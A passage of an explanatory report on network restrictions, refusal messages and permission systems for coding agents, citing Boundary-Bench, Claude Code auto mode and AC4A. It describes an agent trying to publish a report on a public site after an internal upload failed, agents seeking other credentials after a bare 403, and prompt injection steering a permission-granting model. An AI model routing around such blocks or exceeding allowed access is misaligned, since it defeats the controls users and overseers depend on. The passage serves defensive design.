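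Whether a workaround violates a rule can depend on the reason for the rule. To show that one Terminal-Bench task was still solvable when the allowlist excluded Hugging Face, Davidovich and colleagues downloaded a model from copies on GitHub, which they confirmed were identical to the original. A company that blocked Hugging Face only to limit the number of hosts would have no reason to object, but the download would defeat a block meant to keep out unreviewed models. An agent can't tell from a blocked connection which reason applies.

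An agent can also respond to an ordinary failure by trying something unsafe. In an example from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. A domain allowlist that included the site would have allowed the request.

### What a refusal message should contain

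In Boundary-Bench, a blocked domain returned only the number 403, which an agent could mistake for a problem with its token and go looking for another one. A better message for a blocked package host could be:

```
403 Refused by company network policy: package-sources
Blocked: cran.r-project.org
Reason: packages must come from reviewed registries
Retrying or using another credential will not help.
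Allowed instead: conda.anaconda.org
To request access, ask the user and quote reference 4821.
```

The first two lines distinguish the refusal from a technical fault and identify what the proxy blocked. The reason helps the agent choose another approach that follows the rule, and the next line discourages it from retrying pointlessly or searching for tokens. The last two lines give the agent something it is allowed to do. The message should not contain secrets or a way for the agent to approve its own request.

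Many programs show only the status code when a proxy refuses an encrypted connection, so the agent may never see the proxy's explanation. The harness can solve this by reading the explanation from the proxy's log and adding it to the command's output. It can also list the main restrictions for the agent at the start of the session.

None of these experiments compared different messages, so the case for a detailed refusal message is mostly common sense. OpenCode's seven requests show that naming the control isn't always enough. It also helps to limit repeated refusals, as Claude Code does in its "auto mode", where a second model checks tool calls in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each refusal includes a reason and an instruction to find a safer path without routing around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person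 has to take over, and if nobody is present, Claude Code ends the session. A team that applies such a limit to network refusals should count automatic retries as one refusal, since a single package installer could otherwise reach the limit of three on its own.

The system also needs a policy for granting more access. *AC4A* (2026), which presents a prototype permission system for agents, treats refusals as a normal part of operation and offers four responses. The agent can ask the user for the missing permission or look for a way to do without it. A language model can also work out which permission is missing, then either wait for the user's approval or grant it automatically. The first two responses are safest when the user sets permissions by hand, because prompt injection could manipulate a model that sets them. Automatic granting provides no security beyond a record of what happened.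 *AC4A* also shows the user exactly which part of a permission is missing, so a small request doesn't lead to a broad grant.

### Fewer interruptions for the user

Enforcement can also save users the work of approving commands. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running most commands, because any of them could do harm. This was the usual default until August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. With a sandbox, Claude Code can run commands within set limits and ask only when a command needs something outside them. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but it doesn't explain how it measured this, and its own engineers may not be typical users.

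Fewer prompts may make people read the remaining ones more carefully. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment that showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command per session, and 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

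Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake. The decline over a session is still a good reason to ask less often. If the 84% reduction applied to a session with 60 prompts, about ten would remain, and the user might never reach the point where attention was lowest.

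Even early in a session, though, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command. Reducing prompts is therefore no substitute for limits that apply whatever the user clicks. Many of the prompts also come back if the allowlist omits hosts the project needs every day.

These savings don't appear in Boundary-Bench because its agents ran unattended under every policy and never waited for approval. For a team that now approves commands by hand, restrictions would replace some of that waiting, so the benchmark's figures probably overstate the net overhead. Neither Anthropic nor Davidovich and colleagues measured how long agents wait for approval.
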